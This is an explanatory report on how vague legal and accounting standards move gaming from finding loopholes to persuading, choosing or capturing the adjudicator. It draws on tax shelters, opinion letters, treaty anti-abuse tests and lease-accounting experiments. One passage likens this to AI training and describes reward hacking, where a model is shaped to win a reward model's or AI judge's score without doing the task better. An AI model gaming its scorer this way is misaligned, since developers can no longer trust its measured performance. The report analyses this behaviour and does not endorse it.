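# How vague standards shift gaming from finding loopholes to persuading, choosing and capturing the decision-maker

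## Rules, standards and the people who apply them

Economists of law define a rule as a command whose content the lawmaker fixes before anyone acts, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard is a command whose content someone settles after the act, when applying it. A driver told to "drive at a reasonable speed" knows little about what is allowed until a judge decides whether 62 on a wet road was reasonable. In this report, an adjudicator is anyone who settles the content of a standard in this way, whether a judge, an auditor, a bank examiner or a person grading an AI model's answers.

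People search rules for loopholes, and a common remedy is to replace the rule with a standard or back it up with one. Versions of this remedy appear in tax, accounting, employment law and medicine, and developers of AI models use something close to it when they train models on judgements of quality. People may then stop gaming the requirement, or they may shift their efforts from its wording to the person who applies it.

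### When the content arrives

In 1992 Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. He restated the distinction in an encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), using pollution as an example. A rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard forbids the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide, after a release, which substances those are.

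Under this definition, the distinction is a matter of degree and does not depend on wording alone. If everyone knows that the court will rely on a recent government study of dangerous chemicals, the standard works almost exactly like a rule containing the study's results. By the same reasoning, a standard that courts have applied in hundreds of published decisions has become somewhat more like a rule, and people can again look for loopholes in it.

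Kaplow also separates timing from precision. A rule can take more into account than a standard does in practice. A tax code, for example, is far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked an open-ended question about what a taxpayer ought to pay. Many writers assume that standards are subtler because an adjudicator applying one may consider everything, but adjudicators have limited time, and the parties to an ordinary negligence dispute do not commission many expert studies.

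A standard can close loopholes that a rule leaves open. Suppose a factory replaces a solvent on the list of hazardous substances with an unlisted chemical relative that is just as toxic. The factory now obeys the rule, but the river is no cleaner. Under the standard the switch gains nothing, because the court asks whether the new solvent is hazardous, and it is. Tests of purpose work the same way. A party can arrange its affairs to fit any wording, but the form of an arrangement does not by itself settle its purpose. David Weisbach, a tax scholar, has defended anti-abuse standards in tax law along these lines. The lawmaker could instead keep lengthening the list, and Kaplow allows that a more complex law may even save money if it discourages manipulation, but whoever writes the list has to foresee each substitution.

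This is a real advantage. It does take for granted that the court will recognise a hazardous solvent when it sees one.

### What a decision depends on

The adjudicator's decision is J(x, m, j), where x is the conduct, m is the argument or presentation that comes with it, and j is the adjudicator. J is 1 when the decision is favourable and 0 when it is not. V(x) is 1 when the conduct actually achieves what the command was meant to bring about and 0 when it does not. Gaming is a favourable decision for conduct that fails the purpose (J = 1 and V = 0).

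Under a precise rule, J depends mainly on x, so gaming means looking for conduct that satisfies the rule's wording but defeats its purpose, like using the unlisted solvent. A standard is meant to bring J closer to V, but it requires the adjudicator to form a view of V(x), which lets m and j influence J more. Two factories with identical discharges might get different decisions because one hired a better toxicologist or they came before different judges.

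Parties dispute facts under rules as well. A driver charged with doing 58 in a 55 zone can challenge the radar gun, and one magistrate will believe the driver where another would not. Kaplow observes that parties to litigation in general will often spend too much if left free to do so, because their private gain from swaying the outcome exceeds any social gain from a more accurate one. A standard lets the parties argue about how to characterize what happened, in addition to the arguments about what happened that they could have under a rule. How much room for argument this adds will vary, and a rule that depends on facts nobody can observe may well leave more room than a standard applied to obvious cases.

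The same three letters describe the training of AI models. The model being trained is called the policy. It produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scorer, j, may be a reward model, which developers have trained on human preferences, or an AI judge, a language model they ask to grade or compare outputs. Sometimes they give the AI judge a rubric, a written list of criteria to check one by one. The criterion "the answer states the dose in milligrams" is close to a rule, while "the answer is helpful" is a standard. The substance of an answer, x, and its presentation, m, are hard to separate because they arrive as a single text. When the score rises but performance at the intended task does not, researchers call this reward hacking. This can happen without the policy intending anything, since training reinforces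 whatever the scorer rewards.

### Influence activities

Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, offers an economic theory of why workers try to influence managers who have discretion. Employment contracts rarely compensate workers for decisions that managers make after hiring them. If changing jobs is costly, workers have a stake in those decisions and waste time trying to influence them. Milgrom's remedy is to limit managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a great deal to the people affected and very little to the organisation.

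Influence costs arise even when the person in charge is incorruptible and too sensible to interfere without good reason. *Bargaining, influence costs, and organization* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) treats weak or corrupt management as a separate problem, which honest and wise managers with the right incentives could reduce or even remove.

Milgrom and Roberts give two reasons why a decision-maker cannot simply ignore lobbying. The first is that a promise to ignore it is not credible. A firm might like to motivate its workers by committing to promote the most productive of them, but when a post falls vacant, it will want to promote whoever looks best qualified for it. Workers expect this, so they polish their credentials at the expense of their current work. The firm cannot commit to ignoring those credentials as long as it keeps its discretion. The second reason is that decision-makers depend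 on other people for information, often the very people whom the decision will affect. The US Congress, for example, relies on the military for information about military spending. It understands that the services have reasons to shade what they report, but it still cannot separate rivalry and career ambition from genuine concern about security, and even knowing everyone's motives would not reveal the underlying facts.

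People distort what they report and spend time trying to influence the decision-maker, and decisions get worse as a result. Organisations defend themselves, for instance by restricting communication with the decision-maker or by promoting largely on seniority, but then useful information goes unheard and less qualified people end up in key positions. An organisation with hardly any visible lobbying may have these problems instead.

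A field experiment among local civil servants in China supports the theory. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* reports that the civil servants tried to influence their particular evaluator, partly by moving effort towards tasks the evaluator cared about more and could observe more easily. In the notation, they changed x itself to suit j. VoxDev's article on the research, *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022), reports that uncertainty about the evaluator's identity discouraged this behaviour and significantly improved performance. Knowing j seems to have made the influence worth attempting.

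Milgrom and Roberts are cautious about extending this argument from supervisors to courts. They argue that courts and agencies mainly enforce rules and must justify each action by the particular rule at issue, so they lack the discretion that a firm's executives have. They think this difference in degree is sometimes large enough to count as a difference in kind. But they also grant that some laws are so vague that courts have considerable latitude. Standards are often laws of this sort. We should therefore expect influence activities to be weaker in courts than in firms, but stronger the vaguer the law is.

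### Conduct that shapes the later requirement

People can also influence a standard without making an argument. If they know that their conduct today will help determine what the law requires tomorrow, they may adjust that conduct accordingly. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, call this strategic influence.

In the example, a bank can hold high or low capital. High capital makes the banking system safer, a benefit b that goes to everyone else, and it costs the bank either c_L or c_H, where 0 < c_L < b < c_H. The regulator wants only low-cost banks to hold high capital, but it cannot see which banks those are and must set one threshold for all. Under a rule, it announces the threshold first. Under a standard, it asks for something like due care, watches what the banks do, and then sets the threshold. A bank that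 changes its capital level, whether or not it has to, pays an adjustment cost k.

When there are many small banks, watching them before setting a requirement can help the regulator a lot. Kotowski and colleagues consider a case where c_L = 0.1, c_H = 1, b = 0.5 and k = 0.05, and the share of low-cost banks is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 percent. In their equilibrium, low-cost banks start with high capital and high-cost banks with low capital, so the regulator can infer the true share from their behaviour. It demands high capital when that share exceeds 55 percent, and no bank tries to move this threshold because none can do so alone. Low-cost banks turn out to have held too much capital 55 percent of the time, and high-cost banks too little the other 45 percent. Even so, expected welfare is 0.076, compared with zero under the best available rule.

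The outcome is different with one large bank. Suppose it would hold high capital if its costs were low and low capital if they were high. The regulator would then take low capital as a sign of high costs and permit it. A low-cost bank would do better by holding low capital too, so the honest pattern would collapse.

High adjustment costs make the regulator's position worse. If k rises to 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, the regulator now finds the large bank holding low capital. Even if the regulator were certain that the bank's costs are low, forcing a change would bring a benefit of 0.5 at a cost of 0.6, so it does not act, and the bank knew that it wouldn't. A rule announced in advance would have secured the same benefit at a cost of 0.1. The regulator cannot impose fines in this model, and a fine for holding too little capital could weaken this result considerably.

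Standards can still work when someone can act strategically. If k = 0.3, a large bank may now start high, because the regulator could take a low opening level as a sign of a low-cost bank hiding its costs, and would find it worthwhile to force that bank up. The regulator then sets a low threshold. A high-cost bank pays 0.3 to step down and saves 1, while a low-cost bank would save only 0.1 and so stays where it is. Each type ends up where the regulator wanted it, which no single rule could have achieved.

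Kotowski and colleagues assume an adjudicator who makes no errors, has no bias and enforces with certainty, which in effect removes m and makes j ideal. Strategic influence remains even so, because under a standard the adjudicator both judges x and uses it as evidence about where the line should go.

### Where gaming can go

Under a standard, then, strategic behaviour has at least five routes open to it.

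- In argument, a party leaves its conduct much as it was and invests in a better account of it.
- Forum shopping means choosing, among the available adjudicators, the one most likely to decide in one's favour.
- A party can use uncertainty, taking a position that is probably wrong and counting on the adjudicator to be unsure or never to look.
- Capture happens when an adjudicator comes to serve the people it judges, or to share their views.
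- Defensive overcompliance is doing more than the standard requires, at a cost, to be safe from an adverse decision, a response that Richard Craswell and John Calfee's 1986 model of uncertain standards helps to explain.

Defensive overcompliance fits the definition of gaming poorly, since the party fulfills the command's purpose and does more than it requires. It belongs on the list because the extra effort is aimed at the adjudicator and may benefit nobody else. Strategic influence can work alongside several of these routes, perhaps most easily capture, because a large party's usual practice may become the adjudicator's idea of what is reasonable.

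A standard may still be better than the rule it replaces. Suppose that under the list of substances, 20 of every 100 discharges that passed were harmful. If the figure under the standard is zero, gaming has ended. If it is 8, all of them passed because of expert testimony, gaming has moved to one of these routes and shrunk, which could happen because persuading a judge is harder than finding an unlisted solvent. If it is still 20, gaming has moved without shrinking.

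A fall in the use of the old loophole is compatible with all three, so it does little to distinguish them. Telling them apart requires a measure of V that does not come from the adjudicator, such as tests of the river water, and a way to vary one variable at a time. An experimenter can hold the conduct fixed and change the argument, or send the same file to different adjudicators, and see whether the decision changes. Random assignment of cases to judges allows a similar test outside the laboratory. If the decision changes with m or j, there is room for gaming under the standard, but the size of the effect means little without the corresponding figure for the rule. The comparison should also count what the parties spent on winning and what the overcautious spent on staying safe, because a standard could reduce harmful discharges and still cost more than it saved.

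## Tax avoidance: arguing that a deal has a real purpose

Legislatures write most tax law as rules. Millions of people earn wages, sell shares and depreciate machinery every year, so it makes sense to settle in advance how to tax these activities. David Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that tax shelters arise from this practice. Drafters write rules with common transactions in mind, so the rules produce silly results for some odd transactions that nobody has thought about. This hardly matters while those transactions are rare. But taxpayers choose their transactions, so once an adviser notices that an odd one produces a deduction without a real loss, clients start doing it for the deduction and it becomes more common.

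Weisbach would keep the tax rules simple and back them with a standard that lets courts disregard a deal that fits the wording but abuses it, instead of adding a rule for each such deal. Most taxpayers would never encounter the standard. Anyone considering a shelter would have to take it into account beforehand, because shelters are expensive to build and nobody wants to pay for one that a court will ignore. Judges would not need to apply the standard often or draw the line in exactly the right place, as long as they made shelters a bad investment.

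Whether they do is partly a matter of arithmetic.

### A shelter and its paperwork

The main American standard of this kind is the economic substance test, which courts developed over several decades and Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where the test applies, a transaction counts for tax purposes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it other than saving that tax.

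Suppose a company has made a $100 million gain on the sale of a factory and owes 21 percent tax on it, or $21 million. It buys a currency option for $101 million and sells a nearly identical one for $100 million, for a net cost of $1 million, then puts both into a partnership. Suppose a tax rule written for ordinary partnerships sets a partner's cost at the price of whatever it contributed and ignores obligations that may never fall due, such as the one created by selling an option. The company's stake is worth about $1 million, but its cost under the rule is $101 million. The company sells the stake and reports a $100 million loss, which cancels its gain. After paying its advisers $3 million, it is $18 million better off.

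On these facts the deal should fail both parts of the test. Apart from saving tax, a large company has only bet $1 million on a currency for a few weeks, and its advisers' slides are about eliminating the gain.

A company that planned to pass the test could instead widen the gap between the two options, so that it might win or lose a few million dollars, and hold them for nine months. The treasurer, not the tax department, would propose the deal, citing the company's sales in Europe. The board's minutes would record a discussion of currency risk. A bank would supply a profit forecast, and nobody would make slides about tax.

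The forecast matters because the 2010 law also requires a taxpayer who relies on the prospect of profit to show that the present value of the expected pre-tax profit, after fees, is substantial relative to that of the expected tax benefit. If the bank forecasts a $6 million return on the options, the profit after fees is $3 million, a seventh of the tax benefit. If it forecasts $10 million, the profit is $7 million, or a third. The law sets no threshold for "substantial", and currency forecasts are fairly easy to adjust.

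Some of these changes are real. A company that holds a risky position for nine months has changed its economic situation, and the risk will deter some companies, as Weisbach would hope. The minutes, the treasurer's memo and the forecast change only what a court will read. In the previous section's notation, the company has changed x a little and m a lot.

If the IRS, the US tax authority, challenges the deal and wins, the company must pay the $21 million after all, plus a penalty. The Tax Adviser's *The Accuracy-Related Penalty (Part I)*, from a journal for tax practitioners, puts the usual penalty at 20 percent of the underpayment, here $4.2 million. Let q be the chance that the IRS both challenges the deal and wins. Leaving interest aside, the company's expected gain in millions of dollars is

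18 − 25.2q,

which is positive unless q is above about 71 percent. If the IRS examined four in five such deals, it would have to win nearly nine in ten of them to make the shelter a losing bet. And every ten points the company can take off q are worth about $2.5 million, which pays for a lot of minutes and memos.

Taxpayers can also argue that the test does not apply. The 2010 law covers transactions to which the economic substance doctrine is "relevant" and leaves the courts to decide which those are. Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, had avoided tax on a large gain through a series of steps that each followed the code's wording. It argued that a court had to decide relevance first, and that the doctrine did not cover ordinary corporate steps like these. A federal district court in Colorado rejected the argument in 2023 and did not treat relevance as a separate question. The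 US Tax Court disagreed on that point in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), though it found the doctrine relevant to the insurance arrangement in that case. On the Tax Court's reading, a company can try to show that Congress meant to allow its kind of deal before the court examines the deal's purpose.

### What an opinion letter buys

Companies rarely enter such deals without an opinion letter, in which a law firm states how likely a court is to accept the tax treatment. Wood LLP's *Reasonable Basis Underdog* lists the usual levels of confidence, from weakest to strongest, as "reasonable basis", "substantial authority", "more likely than not" and "should", with "not frivolous" below them and "will" above.

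For a long time, a tax professional's letter could protect the client from a penalty even if its reasoning was wrong. The penalty has an exception for taxpayers who had reasonable cause for an underpayment and acted in good faith. According to The Tax Adviser, one way to show this is to have relied on an adviser who had all the pertinent information. This protection was itself an uncertain standard, because whether the reliance was reasonable depends on the taxpayer's experience, knowledge and education, and courts have disagreed about how to weigh these.

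If a letter reliably removed the penalty, the company in the example would owe only the tax it had tried to avoid. The deal would then be worth doing unless q exceeded 86 percent.

The 2010 law took this protection away from transactions that lack economic substance. The Tax Adviser (2012) calls this strict liability, which means that good faith and good advice no longer help. The break-even point in the example falls back to 71 percent, or to 61 percent if the company did not disclose the relevant facts on its return, because the penalty then doubles to 40 percent. The reform can therefore affect the decision of a company that thinks its chance of losing is around two in three, since the shelter is now worth buying only if the company discloses.

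Opinion letters still have other uses. Wood LLP recommends them as text that a lawyer can cut and paste when arguing a client's case, since the client may have only 30 days to answer an official query and may not mention it to the lawyer until the last minute. The letter then supplies arguments prepared before anyone has objected. The good-faith defence also still applies to many other kinds of underpayment, so a company that expects to lose would much rather lose on a technical point than for lack of economic substance, and has a reason to steer the argument that way.

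### How advice drifts

Opinion letters may also change how the profession reads a vague law. In *Probabilistic Compliance*, Raskolnikov (2017) defines compliance as the probability that the authorities would find a position lawful, and argues that the market for legal advice tends to lower it over time. More effort raises that probability but costs money.

He describes how legal advice can go astray when lawyers who work on the same vague term talk to one another, settle on a common reading and grow more confident in it, although no court or agency has said anything about it. Clients then think they can safely do less. In one of his calculations, a position that appears 98 percent likely to succeed is really 63 percent likely to.

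The other is a ratchet. Suppose a tax provision requires a company to transfer "substantially all" of its assets, and lawyers write "should" opinions for clients who transfer 80 percent. The IRS does not challenge the deals, perhaps because it has not had time to look. Lawyers take this as acceptance and start writing "will" opinions at 80 percent and "should" opinions for clients who transfer less. Clients always push for the cheaper reading, so without intervention the reading only loosens. In an example that Raskolnikov calls rather extreme, this kind of drift lowers a position's chance of success from 91 percent to 19 percent.

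The percentages come from his model. He bases his account of the behaviour behind them on his own years in practice and conversations with other experts, and he calls this part of the argument somewhat speculative. Better evidence will be hard to get because privilege keeps most legal advice secret. Lawyers do sometimes refuse to give the opinion a deal needs. Latham & Watkins would not give a "should" opinion on a merger between Energy Transfer and the Williams Companies, a deal originally worth $33 billion, and in 2016 a Delaware court found the refusal reasonable and let Energy Transfer withdraw. But Energy Transfer was the firm's client and by then wanted to get out of the deal, so the case is weak evidence of how lawyers respond when a client presses them for a favourable opinion.

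As a remedy, Raskolnikov proposes that the government either clarify the law or keep repeating that it is unclear. IRS officials have taken the second approach by reminding practitioners that they do not recognise the "Wall Street Rule", the belief that a long-standing market consensus protects a tax treatment from attack. The IRS and the Treasury eventually took the first approach with companies that move their legal home abroad. Such a company escapes a punitive tax regime if it has "substantial business activities" in its new country. Over about ten years, the agencies interpreted this phrase first with a list of factors, examples and a safe harbour, then with the factors alone, and finally with a rule that requires 25 percent of the group's employees, pay, assets and income to be in that country.

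Raskolnikov thinks the final rule improved compliance, and he disagrees with officials who value vagueness because it frightens people. In his simulations, people facing a vaguer standard may well try harder to comply, but their positions are usually less likely to be lawful because they cannot tell where the legal limit is. He recommends clarity only where a regulator knows how to narrow the standard.

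Raskolnikov and Weisbach are probably discussing different behaviour, so Raskolnikov's model may not refute Weisbach's argument. A client in the model can only do more or less of one thing, such as transferring a larger or smaller share of its assets. Weisbach worries about the client who reads the 25 percent rule and designs a new kind of company around it.

### A number in place of a phrase

A numerical threshold might stop advisers from gradually loosening how they read a vague standard. The IRS applied this reasoning to penalties for people who prepare tax returns. Preparers could avoid a penalty if a position had a "realistic possibility" of success, which the regulations illustrated as a one-in-three chance. According to *The Final Return Preparer Regulations*, the IRS kept the figure because a numerical benchmark "helps prevent erosion of the standard".

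Andrew Cuccia, Karl Hackenbrack and Mark Nelson tested this idea in 1995. *An Analysis of the Impact of a Contingent Fee for the Preparation* (Beck 1998) describes the design. Across two experiments, 138 tax managers decided whether a client had to pay tax on the settlement of a defamation lawsuit. The legal authorities gave some support to both answers. The researchers gave some managers a reason to report aggressively, in the client's favour, and others a reason to be conservative. They also varied the professional standard, which was either a vague verbal threshold or a stricter numerical one of 55 or 60 percent. The managers also interpreted the standard and assessed the evidence.

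A practitioner in this position makes two judgements: how likely the client's position is to succeed (s), and how likely it has to be (t). The practitioner can sign if s is at least t. With a verbal threshold, someone who thinks the position has a 40 percent chance can decide that the phrase means 35 percent. With a threshold of 55 percent that route is closed, but the same person can look at the authorities again and conclude that the chance is really 60 percent. (These percentages are invented, apart from the 55.)

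The practitioners used the latitude in the verbal standard's wording to support aggressive decisions, but under the numerical standard they relied on the latitude in assessing the evidence. They did this enough that their reporting was as aggressive under the strict number as under the vague phrase. In *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards*, Nelson (2002) considers this result alongside experiments on financial reporting and concludes that precise standards constrain people less when the evidence leaves room for interpretation.

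Beck's own experiment gives weaker support for the same conclusion. She asked 88 preparers how much travel and entertainment expense an important client should deduct. The law clearly supported $50,000, and the options went up to $125,000. Neither giving preparers the professional standards nor tying their fee to the tax saved made a statistically significant difference to what they chose. With 88 people across four conditions, she could easily have missed a modest effect. Preparers who chose aggressive deductions also rated them as more likely to survive an audit, but they may have chosen those deductions because they sincerely thought they were strong. Cuccia and colleagues set the incentives themselves, so their result is better evidence that wanting an answer changes how practitioners read the law.

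Their experiment compared two thresholds for a lawyer's or accountant's confidence, which is an uncertain quantity, so it does not show that precision is useless in general. A rule that makes people tax residents after 183 days in a country, for example, leaves much less evidence to reinterpret.

### The Principal Purpose Test

The largest recent experiment with a tax standard is the Principal Purpose Test, which governments have added to more than 2,300 tax treaties since 2015 (Cohen 2026, *Crystals and Mud in International Taxation*). Tax treaties reduce the tax that one country charges on income flowing to residents of another, and companies from third countries have long set up paper subsidiaries to claim the lower rates. Under the test, a tax authority may refuse a treaty benefit if it can reasonably conclude that obtaining the benefit was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement.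 The taxpayer can still keep the benefit by establishing that granting it fits the object and purpose of the treaty provision.

The treaty test is harder on taxpayers than the American test. A company with a substantial business purpose may pass the purpose part of the economic substance test even if it also wanted to save tax. Under the treaty test, a good business reason is not enough, because saving tax may also have been a principal purpose. The company has to argue that the tax saving was a minor consideration, or that giving it the benefit fits the treaty's purpose.

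Critics have compared the test to an atomic bomb and to Sauron's ring. Robert Stack, who negotiated for the United States and rejected the test, objected that a company might fail it merely by following its tax advisers' advice on how to structure its affairs. If he is right, companies have a good reason to leave that advice out of their written records.

Cohen thinks the critics exaggerate, partly because published rulings will make this standard more like a rule, as they do with other standards. If a court has found 80 miles per hour unreasonable on some road and 70 reasonable, a third ruling against a driver who did 73 leaves only speeds between 70 and 73 in doubt. Clear cases also tend not to reach a ruling. Someone who drove at 110 on ice will usually admit it or settle, so courts keep seeing disputes close to the line, and judges eventually adopt a rule to save time. Cohen expects national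 courts to do this for the treaty test well before the OECD, the organisation that drafted it, adds rules, which would require its 38 member states to agree.

A rule can turn back into a standard as people bring cases in which it looks unfair and judges make exceptions. In 1947, for example, the US Supreme Court laid down a flat antitrust rule against tying, in which a seller makes customers buy one product to get another. By 1984 it applied the rule only under certain conditions, and in 2001 an appeals court in the Microsoft litigation returned to judging ties involving platform software case by case.

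Companies may welcome firmer rules, but such rules weaken a standard adopted to stop shelters, because a company that knows which facts won the last case can arrange the same facts for its next deal. Weisbach's standard is therefore strongest when it is new, which is also when honest taxpayers have the most trouble knowing what it requires. The rules of thumb that Raskolnikov describes give planners the same confidence as published rulings, but have no legal authority.

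Cohen's other reason for calm is that no international tax court exists to impose one reading of the test. Countries that want to attract investment can interpret it narrowly, and companies can route their deals through them. The Supreme Court of Canada offered a possible model in its 2021 *Alta Energy* decision, which concerned Canada's general anti-abuse rule and not the treaty test. The company had moved its seat to Luxembourg to obtain a treaty benefit. The court allowed the benefit because Canada had known when it signed the treaty how easily a company could become resident in Luxembourg. Other commentators doubt that this reasoning will apply to newer treaties, whose preambles state that they are not meant to create opportunities for tax avoidance.

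Cohen is making a forecast, and courts have not yet settled most of the test's terms. But companies have profited before when countries interpreted tax rules differently. McDonald's had a Luxembourg subsidiary with an American branch. The United States decided that its treaty with Luxembourg did not allow it to tax the branch, while Luxembourg exempted the branch's income on the ground that the United States could tax it.

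## Accounting: managers and auditors under precise and imprecise standards

Accounting allows a closer comparison than tax does, because American accountants long used a numerical test to classify leases, while accountants following international standards classified the same contracts using a phrase.

A company that borrows money to buy a machine shows both the machine and the debt on its balance sheet. A company that leases the machine for nearly all of its working life is in much the same position, because it owes years of payments and bears most of the risks of ownership, such as the machine becoming obsolete. Accountants called this a capital lease, and the company had to report it as if it had bought the machine on credit. Other leases were called operating leases, and managers often preferred them because they kept the debt off the balance sheet.

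*How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (Lim and Cheng, 2016) describes the American test, under which a lease of new equipment was a capital lease if it lasted at least 75 percent of the equipment's estimated life, or if the payments were worth at least 90 percent of the equipment's fair value. The international test asked, among other things, whether the lease covered "the major part" of the asset's life. Both standard-setters replaced these tests in 2016, but much of the research uses them.

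Suppose a machine will last 20 years. Under the 75 percent test, a lease of 15 years is a capital lease and a lease of 14 years and 11 months need not be. Under the phrase "the major part", a manager would have to argue that 14 years and 11 months is not the major part of 20 years, which would be hard, though an 11-year lease would leave more room for argument. Companies did respond to the American numerical tests. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, by Hunter, Rose and colleagues, cites a 1988 study by Imhoff and Thomas, which found that after a new standard moved capital leases from the footnotes onto the balance sheet, companies that had relied on capital leases reported significantly fewer of them and more operating leases.

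### What auditors remembered

The adjudicator here is the auditor, an accounting firm that the company pays to check its accounts. If the auditor thinks the figures break the standards, it can insist on an adjustment.

Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest firms about clients they believed were trying to manage earnings, that is, to steer reported profit towards a figure that suits management. The auditors described 515 attempts. The researchers called a standard precise if it used a numerical threshold or specifically allowed or forbade the treatment. They called an attempt structured if the client had changed the timing or nature of a contract, transaction or activity, rather than biasing a judgement or an estimate.

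| Kind of attempt | Attempts | Auditor let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Precise standard, structured | 46 | 39 (85%) |
| Precise standard, not structured | 156 | 59 (38%) |
| Imprecise standard, structured | 21 | 14 (67%) |
| Imprecise standard, not structured | 292 | 177 (61%) |

Managers structured 23 percent of their attempts under precise standards and only 7 percent under imprecise ones, where they relied almost entirely on judgement. As with tax shelters, managers have less reason to pay for structuring if the result might be rejected.

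Once a client had built a transaction to fit a precise standard, the auditor rarely objected. Nelson, who reprints these counts in his review of the research, adds that auditors were usually reluctant to argue for substance over form even when the standard warned that its criteria did not cover every case. Backing up a precise rule with a vague one, as Weisbach recommends for tax, may do little if the person who has to apply the vague rule is reluctant to use it.

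Most attempts under precise standards involved no structuring, though, and auditors blocked 62 percent of those. The client often seemed not to know the rule. Gibbins and colleagues surveyed 93 audit partners and found that auditors also negotiate from a stronger position when they can point to a rule.

Under an imprecise standard, managers may be able to manipulate earnings just by changing an estimate. For example, a manufacturer has to set aside money for future warranty claims without knowing exactly how much it will need. If the honest estimate is $40 million, management might enter $50 million in a good year and release the extra $10 million in a bad one. Yim (2013), in *Mixture and Continuous 'Discontinuity' Hypotheses*, quotes a 1998 speech in which Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compared such reserves to cookie jars.

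Auditors often allowed these attempts because they could not prove the client wrong, or because the attempt lowered the current year's profit and so looked cautious or too small to matter. That helps managers who set aside profit now to report in later years. Of all 515 attempts in Yim's breakdown, auditors required an adjustment in 44 percent, lacked convincing evidence against the client in 17 percent, and believed the client had shown compliance in 21 percent. They allowed the other 18 percent for other reasons, usually because the amount was immaterial.

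This is the most direct field evidence that gaming changes form with the standard. It is much weaker evidence on which kind of standard produces more gaming. Auditors let through 49 percent of the attempts under precise standards and 61 percent of those under imprecise ones, but nobody knows how many opportunities managers had under each. The survey also covers only attempts that an auditor recognised and remembered. It probably undercounts successful persuasion, because a structured lease is easy to recognise, while a misleading warranty estimate that the auditor believed would not appear in the survey.

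Auditors were also more likely to require adjustments from small clients. They may have feared losing large clients' fees, or large clients may have employed better accountants.

### Finance chiefs under the vaguer standard

Experiments with managers point the other way. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers classified a lease. Those applying the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively by keeping the lease off the balance sheet. They also agreed with one another more, even though a common complaint about vague standards is that people will read them differently.

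The finance chiefs seem to have worried about being second-guessed. An executive whose lease covers 74 percent of an asset's life can show the SEC the 75 percent test, but one who decides under the vaguer standard that the same lease does not cover "the major part" of that life may have to defend the judgment to a regulator or in court. Weisbach hoped for this deterrent effect in tax. It may also explain why a strong audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, reduced aggressive reporting only under the precise standard. The committee would have had less to add under the vaguer one if the finance chiefs were already cautious.

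Lim and Cheng report that other lease studies found similar results. In an experiment by Jeffrey Cohen and colleagues, 97 auditors were more likely to restrain an aggressive client under a less precise standard. Collins, Pasewark and Riley examined the 2007 to 2009 accounts of some of the world's largest companies and found that those under the American rules were less likely to put leases on the balance sheet than comparable companies under the international standards.

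Marietta Peytcheva found something similar in a task that didn't involve accounting. As Hunter and colleagues describe it, she asked people to classify an image as a duck or a rabbit and gave them a financial incentive to say rabbit. Fewer people said rabbit under a general principle than under detailed rules when the image was ambiguous, but the kind of guideline made no difference when the image was fairly clear.

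These results do not contradict the auditors' recollections, because the experiments test a different decision. Participants receive a finished lease and decide how to report it. They cannot shorten it to 74 percent of the asset's life, so the experiments leave out the main way of gaming a number. But participants can still choose how to interpret the evidence. In the version that Hunter and colleagues used, the lease ran for seven years with an option to renew for an eighth, and participants had to judge whether the renewal price was such a bargain that the company was practically certain to take it. Those who wanted to keep the lease under the 75 percent threshold could decide that it wasn't, much as the tax practitioners in Cuccia's experiment met a strict number by reinterpreting the legal authorities.

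The survey starts with managers who had already decided to try gaming the standard. A vaguer standard may reduce the number who try but make success more likely for those who do.

### Pay, auditors and penalties

Whether a vague standard makes managers cautious seems to depend on what they stand to gain. Hunter and colleagues asked 135 experienced preparers of accounts in the United States and Bangladesh, over half of them chief financial officers, to classify a lease for a company that would narrowly miss analysts' profit forecasts unless it called the lease an operating lease. Some participants learned that the company paid its executives in shares they could sell at any time, and others that the executives had to hold their shares for at least five years. Answers ran from 1 (definitely an operating lease) to 10 (definitely a capital lease), so a lower score meant more aggressive reporting.

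When executives could sell at once, the average was 6.9 under "the major part" and 5.6 under the 75 percent test, in line with the earlier experiments. When they had to wait five years, the order reversed, with averages of 5.1 and 6.4. Across both pay schemes, the averages for the two standards were almost equal, at 6.05 and 5.99. The reversal is statistically significant (p = 0.026). But each group had only about 35 people, whose answers varied widely, so the gap under either pay scheme is not conclusive on its own.

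The researchers expected long-term pay to shift attention from this year's profit, which regulators watch closely, to the debt on the balance sheet, which a vague phrase makes easier to avoid. Their follow-up questions only partly supported this. People were more cautious with the vague phrase when pay was short-term, and concern for the lease's economic substance helped explain that caution, but fear of second-guessing by regulators did not.

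A vague standard can also be a stricter one. Participants who had applied the phrase "the major part" thought on average that it meant 63 percent, well below 75. Some of their caution may have come from this lower threshold rather than from uncertainty about where it lay. Among the 26 who put the threshold between 70 and 80 percent, the pattern was similar but only marginally significant.

Managers also have to anticipate their auditor, so Jamal and Tan (2010), in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, studied the type of standard and the type of auditor together. Their participants were experienced financial managers who had an incentive to keep a lease off the balance sheet. Auditors do not all use their latitude the same way. Nelson reviews several experiments in which auditors gave clients more leeway when the guidance was unclear. In one, by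 Salterio and Koonce, auditors followed the precedents when these all favoured one treatment, but tended to let the client choose when the precedents conflicted. But most of these experiments gave auditors reasons to please the client. When a client exposed them to a high risk of lawsuits, auditors read a vague requirement conservatively.

Boyle argues in the *Journal of International Accounting, Auditing and Taxation* that less precise standards also give auditors an incentive to default to industry norms. If so, companies in an industry can make a generous reading of a standard the benchmark by all adopting it, much as tax lawyers do in Raskolnikov's account.

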